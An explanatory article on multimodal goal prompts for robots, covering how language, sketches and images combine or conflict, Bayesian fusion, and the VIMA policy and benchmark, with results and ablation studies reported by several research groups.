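# Multimodal prompts for robot goals: combining language, images and sketches

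## Robot goal prompts and how two descriptions of a goal combine

A goal prompt is the description of a task that a person gives to a robot. It is usually a sentence, but it can also be a spoken command, a photograph, a video, a sketch or a set of coordinates. Researchers call each of these forms a modality, and a multimodal prompt combines two or more of them. For example, a sentence might include a picture of an object in place of a noun, or an instruction might come with a path drawn over the camera image or a picture of the desired result. People combine forms because a single one is often ambiguous about what the user wants. But two forms can also contradict each other, and then the robot has to act on one, a blend of both, or neither.

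Suppose a kitchen counter holds an apple and two oranges, and the user wants the apple beside the orange on the left. "Put the apple near the orange" could refer to either orange, and it doesn't specify how near. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of setting a dinner table, where a user who cares about exact positions ends up dictating centimetres or correcting the robot as it moves. The paper also compares two policies, which are learned functions that turn camera images and a goal into robot actions, on a real robot with 15 instructions that were ambiguous or oddly worded. RT-1, which took text, left objects about 8.0 pixels from their intended place in the camera image, while the policy that took a hand-drawn sketch of the final scene came within about 4.5. Part of that gap has little to do with ambiguity, because RT-1 had never trained on wording like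 "move left apple near orange", which does narrow the choice of apple.

A goal image, meaning a photograph of the whole counter as it should look at the end, shows which orange the user meant. It also specifies details the user doesn't care about, such as where the pear sits, which way a mug's handle points and how the light falls. Someone also has to produce the photograph before the apple has moved. When Sundaresan and colleagues added five to nine irrelevant objects to the scene, a policy that took goal images made repeated, fruitless attempts in two thirds of its runs, compared with 13% for the sketch policy. Its placement error was about 8.0 pixels, compared with 4.8 for the sketch policy.

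A goal sketch is a drawing of the same final scene. It leaves out clutter, but it can also leave out details the robot needs. A few strokes may not show whether a can is upright or on its side, or whether a circle is an apple or an orange. The sketch policy tended to put cans in the right place without standing them up, and it sometimes moved the wrong object to the right place. These errors may have other causes. The policy that took photographs also failed to stand the cans up, although a photograph shows orientation clearly, and Sundaresan and colleagues suspect that the wrong-object errors came from artefacts in the machine-made sketches used for training. A failed run rarely shows whether the prompt lacked the information or the policy failed to extract it.

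Still, language and sketches are good at specifying different things. A sketch can mark a position on a counter with one stroke, which would be tedious to describe in words, but it can't easily show what the word "upright" conveys. For this reason, Sundaresan and colleagues ended by proposing goals that combine language, sketches and other modalities.

### "Put-That-There"

The proposal is older than learned robot policies. Bolt (1980), in *Put-That-There*, described a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that combined speech with pointing. The system did not control a robot. The user sat in front of a wall-sized screen, with a magnetic position sensor strapped to one wrist, and moved coloured circles, squares and diamonds around the screen. The speech recogniser had a vocabulary of at most 120 words in its normal mode and accepted up to five words per sentence.

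A command such as "put that there" means almost nothing without pointing. The program took "that" to mean whatever the user was pointing at when they said the word, and "there" to mean the cursor's position when they said it. The user therefore did not need to know what an object was called or find a landmark near the target, which matters if the target is a patch of empty screen. The rest of the sentence supplied the action, which pointing alone did not specify.

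The words and gesture in these commands rarely conflict, because the gesture supplies the information that the pronoun leaves out. The hardware could still introduce errors. In *Put-that-there*, a summary of the same project, Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen assumed that speech recognition would never be fully accurate, and they gave the system a voice to ask the user about ambiguous input.

### How a learned policy takes in a goal

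Bolt's group wrote the rule for joining word and gesture by hand. A modern policy has to pick up its own rule from examples. In imitation learning, people first steer a robot through many tasks, and the system records the camera images, the actions and a label for the goal. Training then adjusts the policy π so as to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, that is, to maximise the sum over all demonstrations and time steps of

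log π(action | goal, camera images so far).

*RT-Sketch* used about 80,000 demonstrations. The goal sketches were not drawn by hand for each one; a separate network generated them from the last camera frame of each demonstration. This conveniently guarantees that the goal matches what the robot did, but it also means that the policy is never trained on a goal that conflicts with the demonstration.

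To feed words and pictures into one network, engineers turn both into tokens. A token is a list of numbers that stands for a fragment of text, a patch of an image or a piece of a movement, so the same prompt can contain a picture of an orange next to the word "orange". *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, mixes these tokens by attention. For each token, the network scores how relevant the others are, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the others' contents into that token. In cross-attention, the tokens of one sequence draw on the tokens of another in this way, so the tokens for the robot's recent observations and actions can draw on the tokens for the prompt.

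Many recent systems start from a pretrained network. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built by taking a pretrained model of images and text and training it further to output robot actions. Xu and colleagues call RT-2, from 2023, a milestone because it added action tokens to the outputs of such a model. A designer can divide each continuous movement into a fixed number of steps, which makes choosing the next movement the same kind of problem as choosing the next word. Other VLAs generate smooth movements directly. Both kinds draw on the pretrained model's knowledge of what words and pictures refer to, which would be hard to learn from a few thousand robot recordings.

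### What a second message adds

A prompt is ambiguous when it fits more than one goal the user might have. Probability theory turns this into a quantity. Before any message arrives, each goal has some prior probability. Each message has a likelihood under each goal, which is the chance that a user with that goal would have produced that message. If the messages are independent of each other once the goal is fixed, then

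P(goal | words, sketch) ∝ P(goal) × P(words | goal) × P(sketch | goal),

where ∝ means that one divides by the total at the end so that the probabilities add up to one. The result is the posterior, and ambiguity is the spread of the posterior over the goals.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, worked out the general form of this for robots. They treat anything a person does to guide a robot as a choice from a set of options. The option might be a sentence, a demonstration, a shove to the arm or a press of the off switch. A grounding function ψ maps each option c to the robot behaviour it stands for, and a reward function r scores how much the person wants that behaviour. The person then picks an option with probability

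P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

with the sum running over all the options c′ that the person had. The number β sets how reliably people choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random and the message carries no information; as β grows, only the best options keep any appreciable probability. For several signals Jeon and colleagues multiply the terms, again on the assumption of independence, and give each kind of signal its own β. Their robot infers a whole reward function. A short list of possible goals is the simplest case.

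In this scheme, what the person could have said but didn't matters. A robot that stands still complies with "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have asked for that. Similarly, "near the orange" is evidence against the pear on the counter, because a user who meant the pear could have used a better word.

Now put numbers to the three goals. They are invented for illustration, and the prior gives each goal one third.

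| Where the apple should go | Likelihood of "near the orange" | Likelihood of the sketch | Posterior given both |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the left orange | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| By the right orange | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| By the pear | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The products of the two likelihoods are 0.315, 0.045 and 0.020. Dividing each by their sum, 0.380, gives the last column. The words alone made the two oranges equally likely, and the sketch alone gave the pear a one in five chance. Together they make one of the oranges the clear favourite. The usual measure of spread is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. It is 1.58 bits for three equally likely goals, 1.37 with the words alone, 1.16 with the sketch alone and 0.81 with both.

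In *LEGS-POMDP*, He, Tellex and Liu (2026) built a system that searches for an object from a spoken description and a pointing gesture, and ran it on a four-legged robot with an arm. The system keeps a probability for every place the object might be. It treats the gesture as a cone around the direction of the person's arm, and locations further from the cone's axis get a lower likelihood. A second likelihood scores how well the description matches, and a third comes from the camera. The system raises each likelihood to a power, w, that sets how much it counts, then multiplies the three.

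One test used five objects on a ten-by-ten grid, three of them identical red cups, and the robot could look but not move. After ten looks, entropy had fallen by 34% with language, 41% with gesture and 61% with both. In simulated searches, the robot found the object 71% of the time with language alone, 62% with gesture alone and 89% with both. It found the object 48% of the time with no instruction, so a fair part of each score comes from search alone. The simulations also drew their gestures and descriptions from the same sort of probability model that the robot used to interpret them, which made the task easier than it would be with a real user.

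Similar filters existed before. *Exploring Temporal Dependencies in Multimodal Referring Expressions with Mixed Reality* (2019) describes an earlier one by Whitney and colleagues, in which an object becomes more probable the longer a person points at it.

The 2019 work added the timing of gestures and head movements relative to speech, which was meant to screen out movements unrelated to the request.

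The independence assumption is also less plausible when timing matters. In "put that there", the meaning of the gesture depends on when the word is spoken, so the two are not independent evidence. The model by He and colleagues ignores such links between pointing and speech, as they acknowledge. Sketches raise a similar problem, because a user who adds one has probably noticed that the words were not enough. Jeon and colleagues suggest treating the user's choice of one kind of signal over another as evidence too.

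The words and the sketch in the table are complementary because they count against different goals. The words make the pear unlikely, and the sketch makes the right-hand orange unlikely. Two messages are redundant when they favour the same goals to about the same degree. If the user types "near the orange" and also speaks it, the posterior becomes 0.49 for each orange and 0.02 for the pear. The second message makes the pear even less likely, but the two oranges are still equally likely. If the typed text is only a transcript of the speech, the further drop in the pear's probability is unjustified, because the calculation has counted one message twice.

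Redundancy is still useful. Ernst (2006) notes that in the human senses, one source can stand in when the other fails or degrades, and the combined estimate can be more reliable than either alone. A second modality in a robot prompt can therefore raise the success rate without adding information about what the user wants. It may only make the same information easier for the policy to use.

### When the messages disagree

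If the sketch stays the same, favouring the left orange, but the words change to "near the pear", the likelihoods for the words are 0.05 for each orange and 0.90 for the pear. The two messages now conflict, since each favours a goal that the other makes improbable. The posterior is 0.16 for the left orange, 0.02 for the right one and 0.82 for the pear. The pear is the most probable goal because the words favour it over the left orange by 18 to 1, while the sketch favours the left orange over the pear by only 3.5 to 1.

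Suppose the robot has a poor microphone, and "pear" is a likely mishearing. The likelihoods of the words might then be 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. The combined probabilities become 0.50, 0.07 and 0.43, so the goal that best matches the sketch is now the most probable. The powers that He and colleagues use have the same effect. Raising the original word likelihoods to the power 0.38 gives the flatter set, up to a constant, and the sketch's best match comes out most probable for any power below about 0.43. The result therefore depends on how reliable the words and the picture each are, because the formula has no built-in preference for either.

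The spread of the posterior does not reveal the clash. In the contradictory case with reliable words, entropy is 0.78 bits, slightly lower than the 0.81 bits for the prompt whose parts agreed. A robot that checked only its own certainty would go ahead and move the apple to the pear. The clash does show up in the total used to normalize the posterior. With these numbers, the agreeing words and sketch are 1.14 times as likely to occur together as they would be if they were independent, while the contradictory pair is only 0.66 times as likely. A system can compute this ratio if it is designed to, but someone must still decide at what value the robot should stop and ask.

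The idea of weighting by reliability comes largely from research on human perception. Ernst and Banks (2002) had people judge the height of a raised ridge that they could see and feel at once, and varied the noise in the picture from trial to trial. The best estimate, in the sense of the least variable one, is an average in which each sense has a weight proportional to one over its variance:

weight of vision = (1/σ²_vision) / (1/σ²_vision + 1/σ²_touch).

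If touch has four times the variance of vision, vision gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2, and the combined estimate varies less than one from vision alone. People's judgements came close to this rule. They relied mostly on sight when the picture was clean and mostly on touch when it was very noisy.

Multiplying the likelihoods gives this weighted average when each likelihood is a bell curve and the prior is flat. Averaging makes sense for two noisy readings of one quantity, such as a height, but it suits goals less well. Suppose the sketch marks a spot 10 cm from the end of the counter and the words point to the pear, at 40 cm. With weights of 0.8 for the sketch and 0.2 for the words, the average is 16 cm, a spot that neither message described. If one of the messages is a mistake, the robot should choose between them instead of averaging.

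People may do something similar. Sight and touch never differed by more than 11% in the experiment, and Ernst and Banks note that if the gap were larger, the brain might ignore one sense. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews later theories of perception, in which the brain estimates how likely it is that two signals share a source and combines them only to that extent.

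The *LEGS-POMDP* system had fixed weights and no such check, and it performed worse with bad input than with no instruction. Its success rate fell from 48% without any instruction to 17% with a wrong gesture, 9% with wrong language and 2% with conflicting multimodal input. Its careful handling of probabilities did not prevent this drop, because the likelihoods it multiplied were based on the assumption that the user was roughly right.

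### Conflict inside the prompt and conflict with the scene

Studies of robots use "conflict" for several situations, two of which need separate names. In a prompt conflict, two parts of one prompt cannot both be satisfied, as when the words ask for the pear and the sketch shows the orange. In a scene conflict, the prompt is consistent and the robot could carry it out, but the scene was paired with a different task in training, so the instruction goes against the robot's habit.

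A formal definition from Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, helps to tell these apart. A task is conflicting when no feasible course of action satisfies what the instruction requires, what is true of the scene at the start, and what the objects and physics allow. Their instructions are text only, and one of their four families of conflict consists of instructions that contradict themselves. That family is the closest to a clash between words and a sketch, and the definition can easily be extended to cover such a clash by adding the sketch's conditions. Whether a prompt conflicts can then depend on the layout. If the pear stood right next to the left orange, one spot for the apple might satisfy both the words and the drawing.

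Scene conflicts fall outside this definition. Hou and colleagues describe LIBERO-CF, a test built on the widely used LIBERO set of simulated tabletop tasks, as a set of feasible instructions that depart from what is usual in familiar scenes. Xie and Alanwar create the same situation by keeping the starting arrangement and replacing the instruction with one from another task that is valid in that scene. By contrast, a request for a banana when there is none on the counter has a false premise, and Hou and colleagues count it as a conflict because nothing the robot does can satisfy it.

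In the formula, a prompt conflict is between two likelihoods, while a scene conflict is between a likelihood and the prior. Suppose that in demonstrations with this layout of fruit, the apple ended up by the pear 98% of the time and by each orange 1% of the time. A system that took those frequencies as its prior and then received "near the orange", with the likelihoods from the table, would still give the pear a probability of 0.92. The calculation is correct, but the prior describes how somebody collected the data and has little to do with what this user wants. A policy may therefore handle one kind of conflict well and the other badly, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

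### Why a trained policy need not follow the formula

An imitation-learned policy uses attention weights rather than explicit likelihood calculations. These weights look a little like degrees of trust, but training sets them only to make the demonstrated actions probable. If every demonstration includes a clear sentence and a clear sketch that agree, a policy that uses only the sentence can fit the data as well as one that uses only the sketch or one that weighs both carefully, so the training objective does not favor any of them. The policies differ only when the sentence and sketch disagree, which never happens in the data.

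Modality dropout, which hides some modalities at random during training, removes part of this freedom. The policy has to work from the sentence alone and from the sketch alone, so it cannot ignore either. But training still includes no examples in which the two conflict, so the policy's behaviour in a conflict depends on side effects of training, such as which input the network learned to use first. Xie and Alanwar found that the weight robot policies give an instruction tends to depend on how much information it adds to the scene in the training data, rather than on how reliable it is.

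The formula is therefore a standard for judging these systems, not a description of how they work. It specifies how much a second message should narrow the choice and which message should prevail when the two conflict. Applying it to a real kitchen would require numbers that are hard to get: how often people name the wrong fruit, how inaccurately they draw, and how often they change their mind between the sentence and the sketch. Without these numbers, an experimenter who contradicts a sketch with a sentence can record which one the robot followed, but has no independent basis for calling that choice right or wrong.

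## VIMA: sentences with pictures of objects in them

In the kitchen example, the words and the sketch reached the robot as separate messages. Jiang, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *VIMA*, placed pictures inside the sentence instead, where a noun would otherwise stand. Their paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023, defined a multimodal prompt P as an ordered sequence

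P = (x₁, x₂, …, x_l),

in which each element x is either text or an image. The order matters because a picture's role depends on the words around it. In "Put the {block} into the {bowl}", where braces mark a picture, exchanging the two pictures would reverse the task.

Until then, researchers had mostly built separate systems, with different architectures and training procedures, for following instructions, reproducing a goal image and imitating a video. A shared prompt format let Jiang and colleagues train one policy, VIMA, to do all three. They also expected mixed prompts to be more specific than plain text. Someone who wants a particular cup could ask a household robot to "bring me {cup}", with a picture of the cup in the braces, or set a safety rule such as "do not enter {room}" in the same way.

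### From the prompt to the arm

In the prompt "Put the {block} into the {bowl}", VIMA converts the words into tokens using the vocabulary of T5, a language model. It shrinks each picture of a single object to 32 by 32 pixels, and a small vision network turns the picture into one token.

When a picture shows a whole scene, VIMA first finds the separate objects with Mask R-CNN, an object detector that the team fine-tuned on images from their own simulator. For each object, VIMA keeps a bounding box (the position of its centre, its height and its width) and the cropped image inside the box, then encodes the two and joins them into a single object token. A picture of one object gets a dummy box because the object has no meaningful location. VIMA ignores the names that the detector assigns, so an object token records only the object's appearance and position.

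The mixed sequence then goes through the encoder of T5, a language model that had never been trained on images. Small adapter networks convert the object tokens into a form T5 can take. Jiang and colleagues froze all but the last two layers of the encoder to preserve what T5 had learned about language.

The robot's own observations go through the same procedure. At each step it has a front view and a top view of the table, and the detector turns these into object tokens, typically three to eight. These tokens and the robot's past actions form the history, H. The controller connects the history to the prompt by cross-attention:

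H′ = softmax(Q_H K_Pᵀ / √d) V_P.

This is the weighted averaging described earlier, with queries Q from the history tokens and keys K and values V from the prompt tokens. The product of a query and a key is their relevance score, and the softmax turns these scores into weights. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores from growing with vector length. The controller adds the resulting average to the history token, lets the history tokens attend to one another, and repeats the cycle, 11 times in the largest version. A token for a striped block on the table could therefore draw on the picture of a striped block in the prompt, though training doesn't require this.

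VIMA outputs two poses for the tip of the arm. With a suction cup, these are where the arm picks up an object and where it puts it down, and with a spatula they are where a push starts and ends. The network chooses each pose from a fixed grid, with 50 steps along one side of the table, 100 along the other and 50 for each of the four numbers that describe rotation. The table measures half a metre by one metre, so a step along either side is about a centimetre. VIMA chooses each position and rotation value independently of the others.

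Training uses the imitation objective described earlier, with the prompt P in place of the goal and the history H in place of the camera images. The team also inserted a false object into the detector's output at about one step in twenty, so that the policy would learn to tolerate detection errors.

### Six kinds of task

VIMA-Bench, the set of simulated tabletop tasks that came with the policy, contains 17 prompt templates in six categories.

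| Category | Example prompt | What the pictures supply |
|---|---|---|
| Simple manipulation | Put the {object} into the {object}. | The thing to move and the container |
| Visual goal reaching | Rearrange to this {scene}. | The final position of each object |
| Novel concepts | This is a dax {object}. This is a wug {object}. Put a dax into a wug. | The meaning of invented words |
| One-shot video imitation | Follow this motion for {object}: {frame} … {frame}. | The sequence of positions to reproduce |
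| Visual constraints | Sweep two {object} into {region} without exceeding {line}. | The objects, the target area and the limit |
| Visual reasoning | Put all objects with the same texture as {object} into it. | The texture to match and the container |

In the visual reasoning prompts, the words also specify which features of a pictured object matter. A picture of a striped bowl shows its stripes, outline and size. If the prompt asks for objects with "the same texture as" the bowl, a striped block qualifies. Another template asks for objects with the same profile, so a plain ring can match a round bowl. This helps with a weakness of goal images, which specify many details that the user doesn't care about. "Rearrange to this {scene}" has no such qualifying words. For that prompt, the benchmark checks only the objects in the picture and ignores any others on the table.

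### Invented words

The novel-concept tasks show most clearly what a picture can add. Their nouns are "dax", "blicket", "wug" and "zup", and the program that writes the prompts reassigns them every time, so a dax may be a bowl in one prompt and a block in the next. A policy can't learn in advance what a dax is, so it has to take the meaning from the prompt. On its own, the sentence "Put a dax into a wug" could refer to any object and any container on the table. The pictures identify the two objects but don't show what to do with them, so the policy needs both the sentence and the pictures to determine the goal.

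Adjectives work similarly. A prompt might show two objects, describe one as "kobar" compared with the other, and then ask for the kobar one among new objects. Depending on the prompt, "kobar" can mean larger, smaller, lighter or darker. The pictures in the instruction itself have a neutral texture, so they don't reveal the answer.

The largest version of VIMA succeeded every time on the noun and adjective tasks when the objects were familiar, and at least 99% of the time when they were new. The alternative designs that Jiang and colleagues tested scored between 47% and 74% with familiar objects.

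VIMA did far worse on an invented verb. The prompt defines "twist" as rotating an object by a specific angle, shows several before-and-after scenes that share the angle, and then instructs the robot to twist all objects of some texture. VIMA succeeded 18% of the time. When a prompt stated the angle in words, as in "Rotate the {object} 120 degrees", it succeeded 99.5% of the time, so it could perform the rotation. That task uses five angles. If "twist" uses the same five, guessing would give the right angle about 20% of the time. VIMA apparently did not work out the angle from the pictures.

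### Constraints that a policy may not need to read

The constraint prompts ask the robot to sweep a certain number of objects into a three-sided area without going past a line. A run fails if the spatula sweeps in the wrong number of objects or one of the wrong colour, or pushes one over the line. VIMA succeeded in 93% of runs with familiar prompts. This may not be strong evidence that it obeys visual constraints, because the alternative designs also scored between 81% and 89%, although they did badly on most other tasks.

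The training data may explain this. It included no other sweeping task, so every demonstrated sweep kept to the line. A policy could learn to do this from the movements alone and never use the words "without exceeding". Jiang and colleagues held out a second sweeping task from training. In that task, "touching" replaces "exceeding", and the robot has to sweep differently to stay clear of the line. VIMA and all the alternatives scored 0% on it. The scores don't show whether the policies swept as before or failed in some other way. Still, the 93% is weak evidence that VIMA would follow a constraint it had not practised.

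### Results at four levels

Scripts with access to the exact position of every object and the correct meaning of each prompt produced all the demonstrations. They recorded 50,000 successful runs for each of 13 tasks, or 650,000 in total. Jiang and colleagues kept the remaining four tasks for testing. They tested at four levels, each further from the training data: changes only in where objects lay on the table, new combinations of familiar shapes and textures, new shapes and textures, and the four unfamiliar tasks.

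No existing policy accepted such prompts, so the team adapted three known designs for comparison. The Gato-style policy, based on a general-purpose agent from DeepMind, cuts each step's camera images into 16 patches and puts the prompt and the history into one long sequence. The Flamingo-style policy, based on a DeepMind model of images and text, compresses each step's camera images into four tokens and uses cross-attention. The GPT-style policy compresses each step's images into a single token and, like the Gato-style policy, uses one sequence. The table gives the success rate for the largest version of each, with 200 million adjustable parameters in the controller.

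| Policy | New positions | New combinations | New objects | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIMA | 81.5 | 81.5 | 78.7 | 48.6 |
| Gato-style | 58.0 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 16.8 |
| Flamingo-style | 47.4 | 46.0 | 40.7 | 12.1 |
| GPT-style | 46.9 | 46.9 | 42.2 | 12.1 |

VIMA beat the alternatives at every model size, and its smallest version, with two million parameters, beat the largest version of each alternative at all four levels. The abstract gives the advantage on new tasks as up to 2.9 times. That figure comes from mid-sized models, where VIMA scored 48.8% and the Gato-style policy 12.3%. It is the difference between the two scores divided by the lower one, so VIMA's success rate was about four times as high.

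VIMA's 48.6% on new tasks is an average of very high and very low success rates. It succeeded 100% of the time when a prompt combined an invented noun with an invented adjective, and 94.5% of the time when it had to match textures. It scored 0% on following a demonstrated motion and 0% on sweeping without touching the line. The tasks it solved were similar to ones it had trained on, since it had practised invented nouns and adjectives separately and had matched objects by profile. So its performance on new tasks is better described as recombining familiar kinds of prompt than as understanding new ones.

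### Object tokens and cross-attention

VIMA differs from the alternatives in two main ways, so Jiang and colleagues varied each separately. Replacing the object tokens with patches, a compressed image or a single token per image lowered success at every level. Perfect bounding boxes from the simulator helped only slightly, so detection errors did little to limit the policy. Compressing the detected objects into a fixed number of tokens also lowered success, even with the same detector. The controller seems to do better when it receives one token for each object the prompt might refer to.

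The comparison was somewhat uneven, because VIMA's detector had trained on labelled images from the benchmark while the other policies worked from raw pixels. The team then pretrained the other policies' vision networks on the same images, without the labels. With 92 million parameters and all the demonstrations, the Gato-style policy reached 57.5% with new positions and 12.2% on new tasks, while VIMA reached 79.3% and 49.6%. Extra exposure to the images therefore doesn't account for the difference.

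Cross-attention mattered less than object tokens. When both designs used object tokens, a policy that put the prompt and the history into one sequence did about as well as VIMA at the larger sizes. Jiang and colleagues found that cross-attention still helped, both in small models and on new tasks. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Robot Manipulation with Multimodal Prompts through Pretraining and Multi-task Fine-tuning*, repeated this comparison with 92 million parameters and found almost no difference. With objects in new positions, the single-sequence policy scored about 88% and VIMA 87%, and both scored about 49% on new tasks. Most of VIMA's lead over the Gato-style policy at that size therefore seems to come from the object tokens.

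### Getting the angle out of the picture

In work first released in 2023, Li and colleagues made three changes to VIMA. One was to have the policy choose coordinates one after another instead of independently, so the destination can depend on the object it has decided to pick up. Suppose a prompt asks the robot to rearrange a heart and a cross and then put them back. The robot can return either one first, so a policy that chooses each coordinate independently may reach for the heart but aim for the place where the cross belongs, or reach for a point that matches neither object. Averaging a sketch and a sentence that indicate different spots causes a similar problem.

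The team also suspected that T5 was losing visual detail because it had been trained only on text. They added a residual connection, a shortcut that carries the original object tokens around T5 and adds them to its output.

Their third change was to add a pretraining stage. Any recorded run can be turned into a new training example by putting its camera images into a prompt that begins "Follow this motion". The policy must then infer which actions lead from each image to the next. Ordinary imitation training does little to train this skill, because the policy must choose each action before the result is available.

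The table compares the finished policy with the team's own run of VIMA. Both used perfect object outlines from the simulator, which may be one reason VIMA scored higher here than in the original paper.

| Test | VIMA, as rerun by Li and colleagues | With all three changes |
|---|---|---|
| New positions | 87.2% | 97.8% |
| New combinations | 87.0% | 97.9% |
| New objects | 84.0% | 93.4% |
| New tasks | 49.6% | 59.1% |
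| "Twist", new positions | 13.5% | 100% |
| Rearranging and restoring, new positions | 65.0% | 94.0% |
| Following a motion (new task) | 0% | 41.0% |
| Sweeping without touching the line (new task) | 0% | 1.0% |

The "twist" result needed both the shortcut and the pretraining. The policy scored 20.5% with only the shortcut and 22% with only the pretraining, both close to the 20% expected from guessing among five angles. Replacing T5 with a version pretrained on images as well as text also brought the score to 100% after the full pretraining, which supports the suspicion about lost detail. VIMA's prompts therefore contained enough information, and the policy failed because of how it encoded them and what it had practised.

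That skill transferred only partly to unfamiliar prompts. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues removed "twist" and a stacking task from the training tasks. During training, they also replaced some pictures with text descriptions to strengthen the link between words and objects. They reworded the test prompts to resemble the pretraining prompts. The policy then succeeded on 26.5% of "twist" prompts, compared with 1.5% without pretraining. Its success rate was 74% on following a motion but only 8% on copying the order of a stack.

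### Choosing the second-best match

By 2026, a general-purpose model could handle many of these prompts without training on the benchmark's demonstrations. In *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation*, He, Kang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to match pictures to objects. Another model outlined the objects, and the system controlled the robot by generating short programs. On 12 of the tasks, it averaged 85.5% with new positions (compared with 80.6% in VIMA's published results), 85.0% with new combinations (80.6%) and 84.9% with new objects (78.7%). The paper does not include the policy from Li and colleagues in its comparison. That policy averages about 98% on the same tasks with new positions, but with perfect object outlines. He, Kang and colleagues did not test their system on the four held-out tasks or either constraint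 task.

When a picture replaces a noun, the model can mistake which object is meant. Before adding their method, the team examined failures on a task in which the robot moves an object through several containers and then returns it to the first. About 60% came from misidentifying a pictured object, and in many of these the model had chosen the second-best match. The team therefore asked the model first which objects on the table looked most alike and how they differed, and only then which one matched the picture. This raised the average with new positions from 81.2% to 85.5%. On "twist" the system reached only 50%.

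### What VIMA-Bench measures about intent

VIMA-Bench measures whether a policy can recover the meaning that a program put into the prompt. The program samples the objects, textures and targets and fills in a template. The scripted demonstrator and the success test both use the correct reading. In the earlier formula, each prompt has a likelihood of zero under every goal but one, apart from harmless freedom such as which object to move first. A user's words and pictures rarely specify a goal this precisely. Because no person wrote the prompts, none contains a wrong name or a picture of the wrong bowl, or leaves out a detail that the writer thought obvious.

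The pictures are also easier to interpret than a user's photographs would be, because the simulator renders them from the same 3D models and textures as the objects on the table. A photograph of a cup would differ from the robot's view in lighting and angle, and it would not show whether the user wants that particular cup or any cup of the same kind. The benchmark avoids this ambiguity by defining the target by its shape and texture.

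Jiang and colleagues did not compare pictures with verbal descriptions of the same objects, so their results don't establish that a picture in a simple prompt gives the policy more information than a phrase would. The benchmark has text descriptions for its objects, and "the striped block" might have worked as well. Prompts with invented words are better evidence that pictures add information. An invented word, like a household's nickname for a particular mug, means nothing without the picture, so VIMA's near-perfect scores on these prompts show that a policy can take information from a picture and use it to interpret a sentence.

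None of the prompts contradicted itself, and each training prompt came with a demonstration that satisfied every part of it. It would be easy to write a contradictory prompt by defining "dax" with a picture of a bowl and then asking for "the dax, the square block". VIMA would still produce two poses, because it has no way to stop or ask a question. It is hard to predict from its benchmark scores which object it would pick up, especially as masking or swapping words in the prompts lowered its success rate by only a few points.

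## What VIMA-style policies do when part of the prompt is removed

Removing one part of a prompt and measuring how far the success rate falls is a more direct test of whether a policy relies on that part than VIMA's benchmark scores, which don't show this. *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* (Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) reports this test on four policies built like VIMA and finds that many of the pictures made no difference.

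Parekh and colleagues trained the policies themselves because they could not reproduce VIMA's published results. The model that Jiang and colleagues released scored 66.3% with objects in new positions, compared with about 82% in the paper, and 21.6% on new tasks, compared with 48.6%. Parekh and colleagues could not find out why. Their own version came much closer, scoring 79.3% and 48.6%.

Each of the four policies uses either object tokens or image patches, and either cross-attention or concatenation (the single-sequence design). The team trained each design once on the benchmark's original wording and once on paraphrases. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for the policies trained on paraphrases and tested with the original wording and objects in new positions.

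### The altered prompts

The changes applied only at test time. This is how they affect the prompt "Put the {object} on the {container}", where braces again mark pictures:

| Change | Resulting prompt |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Drop the {object} on top of the {container}. |
| Random words | tablet protocols {object} representation Panasonic {container} |
| Random letters | HVitSn {object} RVe Fmot {container} |
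| Pictures masked | Put the … on the … |
| Text masked | {object} {container} |
| Everything masked | (empty) |

Paraphrasing the prompt did little harm to the policy with cross-attention and object tokens. The success rate of a version trained only on the original wording fell from 79.3% to 78.6%, while that of the equivalent policy with concatenation fell from 79.2% to 71.5%. The table gives success rates for the harsher changes.

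| Prompt | Cross-attention, object tokens | Cross-attention, patches | Concatenation, object tokens | Concatenation, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 82.7 | 63.9 | 80.4 | 67.1 |
| Random words | 56.7 | 45.2 | 56.7 | 45.9 |
| Random letters | 50.8 | 46.7 | 44.8 | 44.3 |
| Pictures masked | 63.6 | 64.8 | 59.8 | 67.1 |
| Text masked | 36.3 | 26.3 | 39.0 | 30.2 |
| Everything masked | 52.4 | 26.5 | 30.9 | 30.4 |

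Each figure averages 13 tasks with 200 runs per task, so the standard error is at most about one percentage point. This error doesn't account for variation between training runs.

### Which pictures mattered

Masking the pictures lowered the success rate of the policy with cross-attention and object tokens from 82.7% to 63.6%. Nearly all of this drop comes from three tasks in which the pictures show an arrangement to produce, so the policy clearly used the pictures in those tasks. Success fell from 98.5% to 0% on rearranging objects to match a scene, from 62.5% to 0% on rearranging and then restoring them, and from 92% to 6.5% on stacking in a given order.

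On the other ten tasks, the average barely changed. The policy still completed "Put the {object} into the {container}" almost every time, although the prompt no longer identified the object or the container.

The most surprising result involves invented nouns, such as "dax", which only the pictures define. With the pictures masked, the policy still succeeded in 100% of runs with familiar objects and 99% with new ones. It also succeeded in 100% of runs with familiar objects when it had no prompt at all. These results make VIMA's near-perfect scores on such prompts much weaker evidence that a policy can get a word's meaning from a picture. The average success rate on new tasks is also weaker evidence of this, because it was 48.0% with the pictures and 47.9% without.

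Parekh and colleagues also compared pictures with verbal descriptions, such as "the letter R with blue and red stripes", which the original VIMA paper didn't do. On the seven tasks that allow the substitution, the same policy scored 87.3% with pictures and 87.9% with descriptions. They take this as a sign that it had learned to connect pictures with words. But it also averaged about 87% on those tasks with the pictures masked, so the comparison doesn't show that it used either the pictures or the descriptions.

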